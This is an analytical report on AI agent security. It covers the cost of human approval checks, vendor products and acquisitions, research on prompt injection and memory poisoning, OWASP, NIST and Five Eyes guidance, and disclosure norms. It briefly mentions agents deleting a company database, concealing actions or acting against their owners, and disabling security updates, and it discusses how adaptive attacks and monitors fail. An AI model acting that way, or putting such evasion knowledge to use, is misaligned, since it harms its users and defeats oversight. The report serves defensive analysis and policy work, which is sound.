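The company can have an employee approve actions before the agent takes them. Each approval takes about a minute, which costs 40 cents at $24 an hour. The company can require approval for every action or only for the riskiest 5%. Suppose for now that the employee catches every harmful action, and that all the harmful actions are among the riskiest 5%.

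| What the employee approves | Monthly cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit if the company bears the whole loss | Net benefit if others bear 95% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | $4,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 | −$3,900 |
| The riskiest 5% | $200 | $2,000 | $1,800 | −$100 |

Requiring approval for every action costs twice as much as it saves, no matter who bears the loss. Requiring it only for risky actions prevents $2,000 of harm for $200, which is an excellent investment for society as a whole. But if 95% of the loss falls on other people, the check saves the company only $100, so the company would lose money by paying for it. The company gains only if it bears more than a tenth of the loss.

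Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added other people's losses to their model. In the invented example, 37% of the company's own expected loss is $37, while 37% of everyone's expected loss is $736. The $200 check is therefore too expensive for the company but good value for society.

Real employees would catch less, and the check on risky actions is worth paying for only if they stay alert. If they refused only 13.6% of the harmful actions, as the testers did in Anthropic's coding study, the $200 check would prevent $272 of loss. If the selection of risky actions also missed a third of the harmful ones, the check would lose money even for a company that bore the whole loss.

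Experience may also mislead the company. At these rates, it would suffer a loss about once every ten months, but would still have a 30% chance of going a whole year without one. A manager who cancelled the check and then saw no losses for a year might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the money spent on it had been wasted.

### What companies can buy

Products for securing agents have five main functions: finding the agents in use, managing their identities, filtering their inputs, monitoring their actions, and testing them by attacking them. Many vendors combine several of these.

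A company can't protect agents that it doesn't know about, and employees can often start using one without asking anybody. Discovery products build an inventory of the agents in use. Dante Security's product also connects each agent's activity to the employee responsible for it, according to *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (Orbach, 2026). In *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, the consultancy Forrester recommends starting with discovery, which is sensible because the other products can't cover an agent that nobody has listed. Evidence on how many agents discovery products miss is hard to find, but an independent tester could plant a known number of agents in a company and count how many a product found.

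Identity products treat each agent as a user with its own credentials and permissions. Oasis Security, for example, sells tools that list and control the credentials machines use (SiliconANGLE, *Cyera to buy nonhuman identity startup Oasis Security for a reported $1B*, 2026). Okta, a large seller of login systems, offers a gateway between agents and a company's tools. Okta (2026) also describes a product that reviews an agent's connections over time, so that the agent doesn't keep access it no longer needs.

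There is good independent evidence that companies need such reviews. PromptArmor found that some read-only connectors had gained the ability to change data, and PocketOS lost its database partly because nobody knew how much access one token gave. This evidence supports limiting access, but it doesn't show how well any particular product does so. Identity products also can't solve the confused deputy problem by themselves, because a hijacked agent still has a valid identity and might use only the permissions it is supposed to have.

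Filters inspect the text and tools that reach an agent, and sometimes what it sends out. CrowdStrike, a large security company, says its filter covers prompts, responses and messages between agents. AIR Security sells a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

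Researchers have tested filters more thoroughly than other protections. Filters that stop the same share of attacks can differ greatly in how much legitimate work they disrupt, and attackers who adapt get past many of them. Most of these tests covered filters from published research, so a commercial filter may do better or worse. A buyer should ask how well it stops adaptive attackers and what share of legitimate tasks the agent still finishes with the filter on.

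Other products watch what the agent does. Rein Security installs a small program, called a sidecar, alongside each agent. The sidecar analyses the user's prompts, the agent's calls to other software and its access to databases (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). It also records each agent's normal behaviour so that unusual actions stand out. This could catch an invoice agent that suddenly copies the whole customer database. It would be less likely to catch a payment of the usual size to the wrong account, unless the product also checks the account number. An agent that does something different every day also has no clear normal behaviour to compare with.

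Developers' experience gives some independent evidence about monitoring, and that evidence is also mixed. OpenAI says its current system would have given early warning of the break-in at Hugging Face, but Anthropic's monitors missed one of the company's own incidents. Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on the warnings.

Some security products test an agent by simulating attacks, so that its developers can fix flaws before criminals exploit them. HiddenLayer's platform includes attack simulation alongside discovery and protection of running agents, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. There is strong evidence that testing finds flaws, since contests and automated attacks have found them in nearly every agent examined. There is less evidence that fixing every flaw a test finds makes an agent safe.

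Anderson gives a reason for doubt with an imaginary product that contains a million bugs. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year for testing finds one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds far more, but has probably still missed that one. Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it at 10%, though the example's figures give about 1%. Agents may be even harder to secure through testing than ordinary software, because an attacker can word a planted instruction in endless ways. But one fix can also remove many flaws at once, as Anderson acknowledges, so a test that reveals a common cause may be far more useful than one that finds many separate flaws.

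### The takeovers of 2025 and 2026

Large security companies have mostly bought agent security instead of building it. By autumn 2025, eight of them had bought startups that protect companies' use of AI. Forrester lists these deals from a period of about 18 months:

| Buyer | Startup | Price | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | A set of AI security products |
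| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Checks on AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Control over how a company uses AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Filters for models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detection of threats to AI systems |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitoring of employees' AI use |
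| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Filters on traffic to and from models |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Coverage of AI in its risk-management product |

Forrester puts the total at more than $2 billion, and the prices in the table add up to at least $2.5 billion. Many of these prices are press estimates. CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025), for example, traces the Lakera figure to one newspaper's report, because the companies didn't disclose the terms.

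Forrester thinks the buyers mainly wanted to avoid being the only major security company with no AI security to sell, though they also wanted expert staff, a quicker route to market and early customers among the largest American companies. Competitors moved quickly. CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Pangea on the same day that Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025). The prices are good evidence that security companies expect demand, but poor evidence that the products stop attacks, because a company afraid of being left out has reason to pay a high price even for an unproven product.

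Customers may still benefit. Forrester expects acquirers to build the startups' tools into firewalls and other products that companies already have, so a small security team wouldn't need to choose and connect several new tools. It also warns that this takes time, and advises customers to ask whether vendors will charge extra.

In 2026 the largest deals shifted towards controlling what agents can access. On 28 July Cyera, a data-security company, announced that it would buy Oasis for $1 billion. SecurityWeek's *Cyera Acquiring Oasis Security in $1 Billion Deal* (2026) ranks the purchase second by price among the 230 security deals SecurityWeek had counted that year. The rationale is that Cyera knows where a company keeps its sensitive data and Oasis knows which people, programs and agents have access, so together they could show, for example, that a mail agent can open the payroll files.

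About $700 million of the price was reportedly in cash and the rest in Cyera's shares. Cyera had raised money weeks earlier at a $12 billion valuation, so part of the price depends on investors' hopes for Cyera itself. Cyera has since completed the purchase.

Two days after Cyera's announcement, Okta agreed to buy Permiso Security, which looks for attackers misusing identities in cloud accounts and, more recently, in AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Okta to acquire Permiso Security in reported $200M identity security deal* (2026) reports a price of just under $200 million, nearly all in cash, which Okta didn't dispute. PYMNTS's *Okta Inks Permiso Purchase to Expand Identity Threat Defense* lists the expected gains, including a clearer view of how agents behave and a sandbox for testing their skills and prompts. Okta already controlled who could log in, and Permiso helps it notice when someone misuses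 a valid login. This addresses the main gap in identity products, although neither company has shown how often the combination would catch a hijacked agent.

Channel Insider's *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* reports that CrowdStrike spent around $400 million on the browser security company Seraphic, and that Check Point bought three small Israeli startups. Browser agents work inside sessions where the user has already logged in, and a browser security product can monitor what happens there.

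### What investors are funding

Startups have kept raising money for agent security while the takeovers continue. The rounds below are from the second half of 2026, except Straiker's, which was at the end of June. A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial investment, and Series A, B and C rounds come later and are generally larger. *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) and Zenity (2026) describe two of the larger rounds.

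| Startup | Amount raised | Month | What it sells | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | $125 million, Series C | August | Security and oversight of companies' agents | Zenity |
| HiddenLayer | $100 million, Series B | September | Discovery, testing and protection of running agents | SecurityWeek |
| Straiker | $64 million, Series A | June | Discovery, testing and protection | Dina |
| AIR Security | $50 million | September | A firewall for skills, plugins and MCP servers | Townsend |
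| Rein Security | $25 million, Series A | October | Monitoring of agents' actions | Wheatley |
| Dante Security | $10 million, seed | November | Monitoring linked to responsible employees | Orbach |

These six companies raised $374 million in total, much of which will go to sales and marketing. They are examples, not a complete list.

*AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports DataTribe's figures for the wider American market in the third quarter of 2026. DataTribe is a firm that invests in young cybersecurity companies. Most of the companies behind those AI security deals are working on ways to secure agents. Identity products and AI systems for running a company's security operations tied for second place.

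AI security took its large share while cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly for the second quarter in a row and seed deals in other industries were at their highest level in about three years. DataTribe says the fall may be ordinary variation. The one-in-three figure counts deals, not dollars, so it can't show whether investors put more money into agent security than before. DataTribe has an interest in the health of this market, but it still reported the decline.

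PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) found that "AI-native" companies accounted for 50.5% of the world's venture deals in cybersecurity in 2025. That figure greatly overstates agent security's share, because it includes companies that use AI to defend ordinary networks.

Much of the wider boom in venture funding goes to a few very large companies. Rounds of $100 million or more took 81% of venture money in the second quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). In the third quarter, twelve companies raised more than $1 billion each. Raising money has become harder for small startups. Zorz reports that investors once expected about $1 million in yearly recurring revenue before a Series A round, while DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong round closer to $3 million.

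This may influence what the startups build. A company that must quickly find $3 million in annual sales has a reason to favour features that look good in a demonstration, such as a map of every agent in the business. Protection against an attacker who adapts over several months is harder to demonstrate, and a buyer may not notice if it is missing.

### Statistics from companies with something to sell

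To use the Gordon-Loeb model, a buyer must estimate how likely a loss is, how large it would be, and how much a product would reduce the risk. Vendors publish many statistics, but few help with these estimates.

When Okta announced its purchase of Permiso, it cited research in which 58% of executives said they had suffered or narrowly avoided a security incident involving AI in the previous twelve months (Salivio, 2026, *Okta to buy Permiso Security in identity threat push*). The figure combines incidents with near misses, so it can't show how many companies lost anything. It may also include incidents that an identity product for agents might not prevent, such as an employee pasting a confidential document into a chatbot.

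Cyera says that non-human identities inside the 500 largest American companies grew by nearly 500% in six months. At that rate, there would be almost 36 times as many after a year. In its sales pitch, Straiker cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that companies will have more than a billion agents by 2029, about 40 times as many as in 2025, which means the number would multiply by about two and a half each year. Both figures could be right, because non-human identities also include the accounts of ordinary software. But a company planning its budget would draw very different conclusions depending on which figure it used, and neither measures how likely an agent is to cause a loss.

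Sales are better evidence of demand, though vendors report these themselves too. HiddenLayer's chief executive says its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and is now in the tens of millions of dollars. SiliconANGLE reports that HiddenLayer's customers include an unnamed AI developer with more than 700 million weekly users. Large, well-informed customers are a good sign, but even they may be unable to tell whether a product prevented an attack or nobody attempted one.

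Anderson illustrates this kind of market with used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay no more than the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a startup that spends heavily on stopping adaptive attackers can't charge more for it if buyers can't see the difference. Anderson and Tyler Moore later wrote that "most users cannot tell good security from bad" (quoted in TaoSecurity, *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

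The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for the largest buyers, which can hire people to attack a product before they pay for it. A small company has to rely more on the vendor's reputation and on what its competitors have bought.

### What developers spend themselves

Model developers also pay for agent security, but their spending is hard to compare with the market for security products. They don't publish separate budgets for it, and most of the cost is probably staff and computing power.

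The publicly disclosed amounts are either small or mostly for something other than agent security. Anthropic has promised defenders up to $135 million in credits and $4 million in donations, but most of this pays for finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software rather than making agents harder to hijack. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it sells computing time at a profit or aims to. Gray Swan's 2025 contest, which tested whether people could hijack agents, offered $171,800 in prizes.

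In 2026 OpenAI acquired Promptfoo, which makes open-source tools for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems. RPDI's *OpenAI Just Bought the Company That Tests AI for Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that the companies building AI are buying the companies that audit it. One purchase isn't much evidence of a pattern, and OpenAI has an obvious use for better tests. Still, a customer comparing OpenAI's agents with a rival's would have reason to prefer a tester that neither company owns.

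Comparing the $374 million raised by six startups, or the $2.5 billion paid for eight others, with Anthropic's $4 million in donations doesn't show that developers spend almost nothing on security. Investments pay for future work, and the price of a takeover goes mostly to the startup's shareholders, so neither measures how much protection anybody received. The comparison also leaves out developers' largest expenses. Before it released Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic doubled within a month the number of people working on safeguards.

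Money that a developer spends on securing a model can protect more people than money that a company spends on a filter for its own agents. If a new model is harder to hijack, as Anthropic's later browsing agents seem to be, everyone who uses it benefits, including people who would never buy a security product. But developers can't decide which files a customer's agent should open or how large a payment it may make, so customers still need to set those limits even as models improve.

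Developers also have reasons to spend too little on security. Anderson points out that a company can gain a lasting advantage by entering a market early, because users attract other users and find it hard to switch. So it can be rational to ship a product now and make it secure a few versions later. The market for personal agents seems to work this way. Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots in the same month, so if either had taken longer over security, the other would have had time to win users.

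Anderson also describes how the makers of a popular platform try to please the people who build on it, leaving users with much of the cost of security. The Model Context Protocol similarly leaves much of the protection to the people who implement it. But AI developers do suffer some consequences of their failures. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed a product and received a subpoena, which gives it more reason to spend on security than the company in the invented example has.

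### What remains underfunded

Private customers and small firms are the most clearly underserved. Most of the products above are for companies with a security team, and Zenity advertises its work for some of the world's largest enterprises. Someone who lets Muse read their email can't install a sidecar or hire testers, and neither can the owner of the building firm, so both depend on the default settings that developers choose.

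Even fewer customers pay to protect outsiders. A company may pay to stop its agent leaking the company's secrets, but it has much less reason to pay for a check that mainly protects its suppliers or a stranger's server. The American rules on cash machines suggest that liability could change this. If the company in the invented example had to cover all the losses, it would gain $1,800 a month from the $200 check. The hard part would be deciding who was responsible when an attacker, the model's developer, the connector's maker and a careless owner had all contributed to the loss.

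Cleaning up after an attack also gets little attention. The products on sale mostly find agents, limit them or block attacks, and Chen and colleagues found the same emphasis in their review of research. An identity product can withdraw a hijacked agent's access in seconds, but it can't correct the false records the agent left behind. Buyers may undervalue cleanup tools because they need them only after other products have failed.

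More money also goes to finding flaws in shared software than to the volunteers who have to repair them. Anthropic's $135 million in credits can pay for some automatic patches, but a maintainer still has to review each one, and the credits don't pay maintainers for their time. By May 2026, maintainers were already far behind on the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Few companies want to pay for independent information either. A company that published its losses from agents would help others estimate their risks, but it would embarrass itself and perhaps attract lawsuits. A vendor that paid for a rigorous public test would risk a bad result, while its competitors could keep advertising their own figures. Making vendors pay for certificates might not help. Anderson and Moore warned that some evaluation schemes for older security products were so badly run that approved products were less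 secure than ones chosen at random. Buyers, insurers or governments would have a stronger interest in an honest result, because they would lose money if a product failed.

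## Research, testing and official guidance

Companies that run agents can get some independent information for free. Universities, government agencies and volunteer groups publish threat lists, tests and advice on agent security. Most of this work is less than three years old, but its ideas come from older fields.

### How the field formed

Researchers in adversarial machine learning study how to fool systems that learn from data. In a classic evasion attack, someone alters a photo so slightly that people see no difference, yet the system mistakes one object for another. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data the system learns from. A planted email resembles an evasion attack, and a false note in an agent's memory resembles a poisoning attack.

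Software security contributed least privilege, sandboxes and the custom of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Research on language models added the concepts of jailbreaks and prompt injection. People from these fields needed common names for attacks, so they wrote catalogues. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains one, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains another, called ATLAS.

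The field is small enough that the same people work on several of its main documents. Apostol Vassilev of NIST co-wrote the institute's catalogue and also reviewed the best-known list of agent risks, from the volunteer security group OWASP, as did staff of Microsoft, Amazon and the startup Zenity. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

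### What researchers have studied

In March 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed work from 2023 to 2025 on attacks against agents and defences for them. They started with about 100 candidates, read about 40 in full and graded the evidence:

| Grade | Kind of source |
|---|---|
| A | Peer-reviewed, with a formal proof or with code or data that others can check |
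| B | Peer-reviewed, without such material |
| C | A preprint or similar work by credible authors |
| D | An industry report |

Most of the evidence on attacks through tools and retrieved documents was graded A or B. In one study, researchers found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code, spread across 11 software frameworks for building with language models. Most of the evidence on defending groups of agents, or on defending an agent over its whole working life, was graded only C. Little work examined how attackers stay hidden after they get in, and shared test environments for tool misuse had only begun to appear.

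The grades mostly reflect how a study was published, so studies on new topics get low grades until they are peer reviewed. Some of the gaps have also narrowed since, as the MemGhost experiments on false memories and Vaid's experiments on cheating among agents both came out later in 2026. Chen, Feng and colleagues found in their much larger review that repairing an agent after an attack remains a gap.

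### What a test has to specify

If a vendor advertises that its mail agent resisted 98% of attacks, the number means little until the buyer knows what the attacker could do. An attacker who can only send one email, as in the MemGhost tests, is much weaker than one who can watch the agent's replies or study the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also distinguish among outsiders, insiders, people who supply the agent's components, and attackers who control an online service the agent trusts.

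The buyer also needs to know how many attempts the attackers had, whether they adapted to the defence, and how much useful work the agent finished with the defence on. All three made a large difference in the tests of filters and trained models.

To make a test repeatable, testers should record the exact model, settings, harness and tools, and clear the agent's memory between trials so that one attack can't influence the next. The agent shouldn't grade itself. Where possible, an ordinary program should do the grading, as in AgentDojo. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that people also review 10–20% of the automatic verdicts.

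Two testers can still report very different numbers for the same behaviour. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks and takes 20 actions in each. It takes one forbidden action in each of ten attacks and none in the other 90.

| What the tester reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that led to a forbidden action | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| The same, after adding 100 harmless tasks to the test | 10 / 200 | 5% |
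| Actions that followed the rules | 1,990 / 2,000 | 99.5% |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an unsafe action rate that counts harmless scenarios as well as attacks, so testers can lower it just by adding easy tasks. Reporting the results for attacks and harmless tasks separately would avoid this.

The paper's example of a release rule also has a statistical problem. A developer would run, say, 100 trials of each kind of attack and reject a new version if the unsafe action rate rose by more than two percentage points on any of them. If the true rate is 10% for both versions and the trials are independent, the new version would fail more than a quarter of the time on each kind of attack, purely by chance. The paper also asks for confidence intervals, which would reveal the problem, but the rule would need far more trials to be useful.

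One proposed measure counts the fewest steps between untrusted input and a powerful action, and doesn't require any attacks. In the building firm's agent, text passes from the email to the model and from the model to the payment tool, so the distance is two. A check before the payment makes it three. This is a quick way to spot an exposed tool, but in its basic form, a check that fails half the time adds as much distance as one that never fails.

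The Frontier Model Forum lists the lack of standard benchmarks as an open problem. A single standard test would make results easier to compare, but developers can train their models on a public test until it no longer measures security well, and outsiders can't check a private one. An independent tester could avoid both problems by keeping its attacks secret and replacing them regularly, although results from different years would then be hard to compare.

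### The lists from OWASP and NIST

OWASP is best known for its list of common flaws in web applications. It later made one for language models, and in December 2025 it published one for agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and over a year of work. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, gives the ten risks and some example incidents:

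| Risk | What goes wrong | Example in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent go beyond its job | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a tool or connector | GitHub's connector |
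| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information changes later behaviour | Gemini |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages mislead other agents | None |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | None |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve harm | None |
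| Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts against its owner's wishes | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks on their list "are not theoretical", but they name an incident for only six. One of those incidents, EchoLeak, was a flaw that researchers found and is not known to have harmed any customer. The list is a good reminder of what to check, but it doesn't show how common each risk is.

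OWASP also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Besides limiting what the agent can reach, as least privilege does, least agency limits what it can decide alone.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against their own list of 193 threats to groups of agents. OWASP's agent security work scored highest, at 65.3%. That figure probably overstates its coverage, because the reported averages suggest a scale from 1 to 3, on which a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. The list of threats is also mostly theoretical, so the score doesn't measure how much real danger the framework addresses.

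NIST began its work on agents with the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). The agency asked companies and researchers how mature the available protections were, how to assess a particular agent, and whether anyone had working ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. The request covered hijacking, backdoors and models that misbehave without an attacker, but not the use of agents to attack others.

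NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov, its priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. NIST presented it as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems instead of securing them once. That approach fits the experience with adaptive attackers, but a company can't use the proof to determine which monitor works.

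On 9 November NIST published a new draft of its catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's notice, the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. It uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier editions used "AI". A shared catalogue helps researchers recognise that they are studying the same attack, but buyers can't use it to compare the safety of agents.

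The Frontier Model Forum published its brief in June, after discussions with security experts inside and outside its member companies. It sorts protections by whether they act in the model, the surrounding system, the harness or the tools. It also divides responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool makers, outside services and users. The Forum represents companies that sell agents, and those companies have an interest in sharing the blame. Still, the brief acknowledges open problems. Common login standards, for example, assume a predictable program acting for one identifiable person or machine, but an agent may be unpredictable and may act for more than one party.

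### Advice from the Five Eyes agencies

The most cautious of these documents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

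- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, so an attacker who compromises one small tool can change contracts or approve payments.
- **Design and configuration:** the system checks permissions only when the agent starts, and keeps relying on that answer after circumstances change.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, for example by turning off security updates because it has to keep a server running.
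- **Structure:** an error or a malicious instruction spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** so many agents and steps contribute to a decision that nobody can establish what caused a mistake.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive task needs doing. They also advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until standards and tests mature.

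Reversibility means that someone can undo what the agent did. The owner of the building firm could have the bank hold each new supplier's first payment for a day, which would give her time to cancel it but might annoy the supplier. She also needs containment, which limits how far the damage can spread, because nobody can recall a leaked customer list. PocketOS had neither when its coding agent deleted its database.

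The guidance has more than a hundred recommendations but doesn't grade the evidence for them. Research and experience support some much better than others:

| Recommendation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, isolation, approved tools and short-lived credentials | Long use in other software; sandboxes protected OpenClaw's rivals where developers had applied them throughout | Tested engineering |
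| Backups and ways to undo changes | Long use with files and databases, but no help with stolen data | Tested engineering, with limits |
| Prompt injection filters and ranking instructions by source | They stop many attacks, but adaptive attackers beat most published defences | Tested, but unreliable |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Few testers in Anthropic's coding study refused a dangerous command | Tested, and often weak |
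| Agreement between several agents before a risky action | Agents have accepted false claims that another agent had approved a task | Mostly an aspiration |
| Trust scores for agents and alarms for changing goals | The agencies cite no results | An aspiration |

A mature technique can still give little protection against a particular attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the cleaning of incoming documents as highly mature, but it removes hidden code and formatting and leaves a malicious instruction in plain English untouched.

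The agencies also recommend giving agents more freedom gradually, using continuous evaluation to decide when. But they warn that the results of current evaluations may change with small differences in wording and may only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation following this advice should therefore increase an agent's freedom only by a small, reversible step after a good test result.

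None of this guidance is binding. OWASP has no power to enforce its list, NIST only requested information, and the Five Eyes document disclaims responsibility for losses. The guidance could still affect what companies buy. TechInformed expects agents with broad default permissions or poor records of their actions to face tougher review from customers' security, legal and purchasing teams. A customer can also make a recommendation binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

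### The cost of waiting

Refusing to use agents also has costs. In the invented example of the purchasing agent, the expected loss was $2,000 a month. If each of its 10,000 monthly actions saved an employee two minutes, at 40 cents a minute, the agent would save $8,000 a month. Banning it would avoid the loss but leave the company $6,000 a month worse off, before counting the agent's running costs.

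This calculation is a poor guide for a hospital or a power company, where the harm from one rare failure could outweigh years of savings and fall mostly on other people. The agencies wrote mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry, so their caution makes sense for many of their readers, but less so for a small firm that wants an agent to draft replies.

A ban may also fail to keep agents out. TechInformed cites a survey in which 82% of companies had found agents they hadn't known about. The survey was commissioned by Token Security, which sells security products and benefits from concern about hidden agents. But if even a much smaller share of companies have hidden agents, a strict ban could drive more employees to use agents without telling the security team.

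The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is hardest to follow in security work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the guidance in May, and by December it wanted organisations to install patches within hours. Many may need agents to work that fast, but changing live systems is not a low-risk task. Organisations can still reduce the danger, though not eliminate it, by having the agent test each patch on a copy of the system and by following the agencies' advice to keep changes easy to reverse.

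In its January request, NIST warns that insecure agents could discourage adoption and so hold back American competitiveness. On this view, good security speeds up adoption in the long run. That is plausible for large customers, which can refuse to buy insecure agents, but Muse gained millions of users within weeks while prompt injection remained unsolved.

### Is a planted sentence a flaw?

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately, gives the maker time to fix it and then publishes the details. Serious flaws often get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to each flaw the same way. Some companies also pay outsiders for reports through bug bounties. These practices work best when a flaw is easy to reproduce and an update can remove it.

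Some flaws in agents fit this pattern. The makers of several frameworks fixed their share of the 19 code-execution flaws through the CVE system. EchoLeak also received a CVE number even though it relied on a planted email, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

Prompt injection in general fits poorly into bug bounty programs, because an attack may work only once in fifty tries and blocking one wording doesn't stop the next. A vendor can reasonably argue that a model's tendency to obey planted text is a known limitation, and that if it paid a bounty for every new wording, it would pay repeatedly for the same discovery. A researcher can reply that customers lose the same data whatever the cause. If vendors reject such reports, researchers have less reason to keep their findings private.

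Vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route data leaves by, which suggests a compromise on which reports to accept. A vendor could accept a report when planted text gets an attacker something the product should have protected, such as a customer's mail, and reject one that only makes a chatbot say something silly. This would also suit bug bounties, because the vendor would pay for reports of routes it can close.

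Vendors and researchers would still disagree about who should make the repair. In its objection to the MemGhost tests, for example, OpenClaw holds the owner responsible for isolating mail. Changing the default settings would probably protect more people than publishing advice.

Accidents without an attacker need different reporting rules, because there may be no flaw to catalogue. In October 2026, after the summer's break-ins by agents under test, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies ask developers to tell the affected parties, the government and the public. Their definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so a company whose agent is hijacked this way has to look elsewhere for advice on whom to tell.

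Users may stay exposed even after a vendor accepts a report. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring how long it takes for half of the vulnerable installations to get the fix. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can update every customer at once, while each owner of an OpenClaw installation has to update it separately. The measure can't be applied to the model's underlying tendency to obey planted text, because no update yet removes it.
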